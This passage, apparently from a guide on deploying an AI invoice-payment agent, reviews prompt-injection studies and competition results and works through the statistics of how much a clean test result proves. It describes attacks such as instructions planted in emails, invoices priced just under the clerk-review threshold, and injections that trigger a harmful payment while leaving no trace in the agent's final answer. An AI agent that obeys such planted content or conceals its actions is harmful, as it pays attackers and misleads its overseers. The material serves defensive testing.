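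Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with five models in *AutoDojo*. PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions, stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent but let 28.0 percent of adaptive attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues had achieved a 71 percent success rate against the same filter in a different set-up, so one adaptive test isn't enough to establish how well a defence works. Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, held up against the attacks in *AutoDojo*.

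Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action, as in "do whatever the email asks". The Acme request specifies the action but not the account or amount. An approver should therefore test with requests as staff actually write them.

These adaptive tests focus on planted instructions. To test false values, the tester should know the company's checks and choose invoices to get past them, for example by billing just below the amount at which the agent asks a clerk. People who did not build the system should do some of this testing.

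### What a clean result can establish

Suppose the agent makes no harmful payments in $n$ independent test cases. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1 - p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,054 cases, the bound is about 0.28 percent. To bring the bound below 0.1 percent, the agent would need about 3,000 cases without a failure.

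InjecAgent's 1,054 cases are not independent, however, because they reuse the same 17 user requests. Zhan and colleagues found that success depended more on the user's request than on the attacker's instruction. If results within a group of $m$ cases have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of cases is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}.$$

With $m = 62$ and $\rho = 0.1$, which is roughly what their figures imply, the 1,054 cases give about as much information as 148 independent ones, and the bound rises to 2.0 percent. If the user's request completely determined the result, there would be only 17 independent cases and the bound would be 16 percent. Testing one invoice ten times likewise gives much less information than testing ten different invoices.

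The same calculation applies to false alarms. A defence that allowed all ten approved changes in *NetInjectBench* could still block up to 26 percent of such changes in practice. Most real invoices are good, so a test with hundreds of attacks and only ten good invoices would be a poor guide to how many warnings the company's clerks will receive.

The bound also assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test. Suppose a forger could write 10,000 different invoices, ten of which would fool the agent. A random sample of 1,054 would miss all ten about 35 percent of the time. A forger who finds one of the ten can keep using it, and will succeed far more often than the 0.1 percent average across all 10,000.

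*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts against 13 models succeeded. Most attacks counted as successful only if they caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew more about the agent's task than most real attackers would, so real rates may be lower.

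Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. If each attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 600 independent attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The company should therefore limit how many invoices a sender can submit and how much the agent can pay without involving a clerk, even if the agent passed every test.
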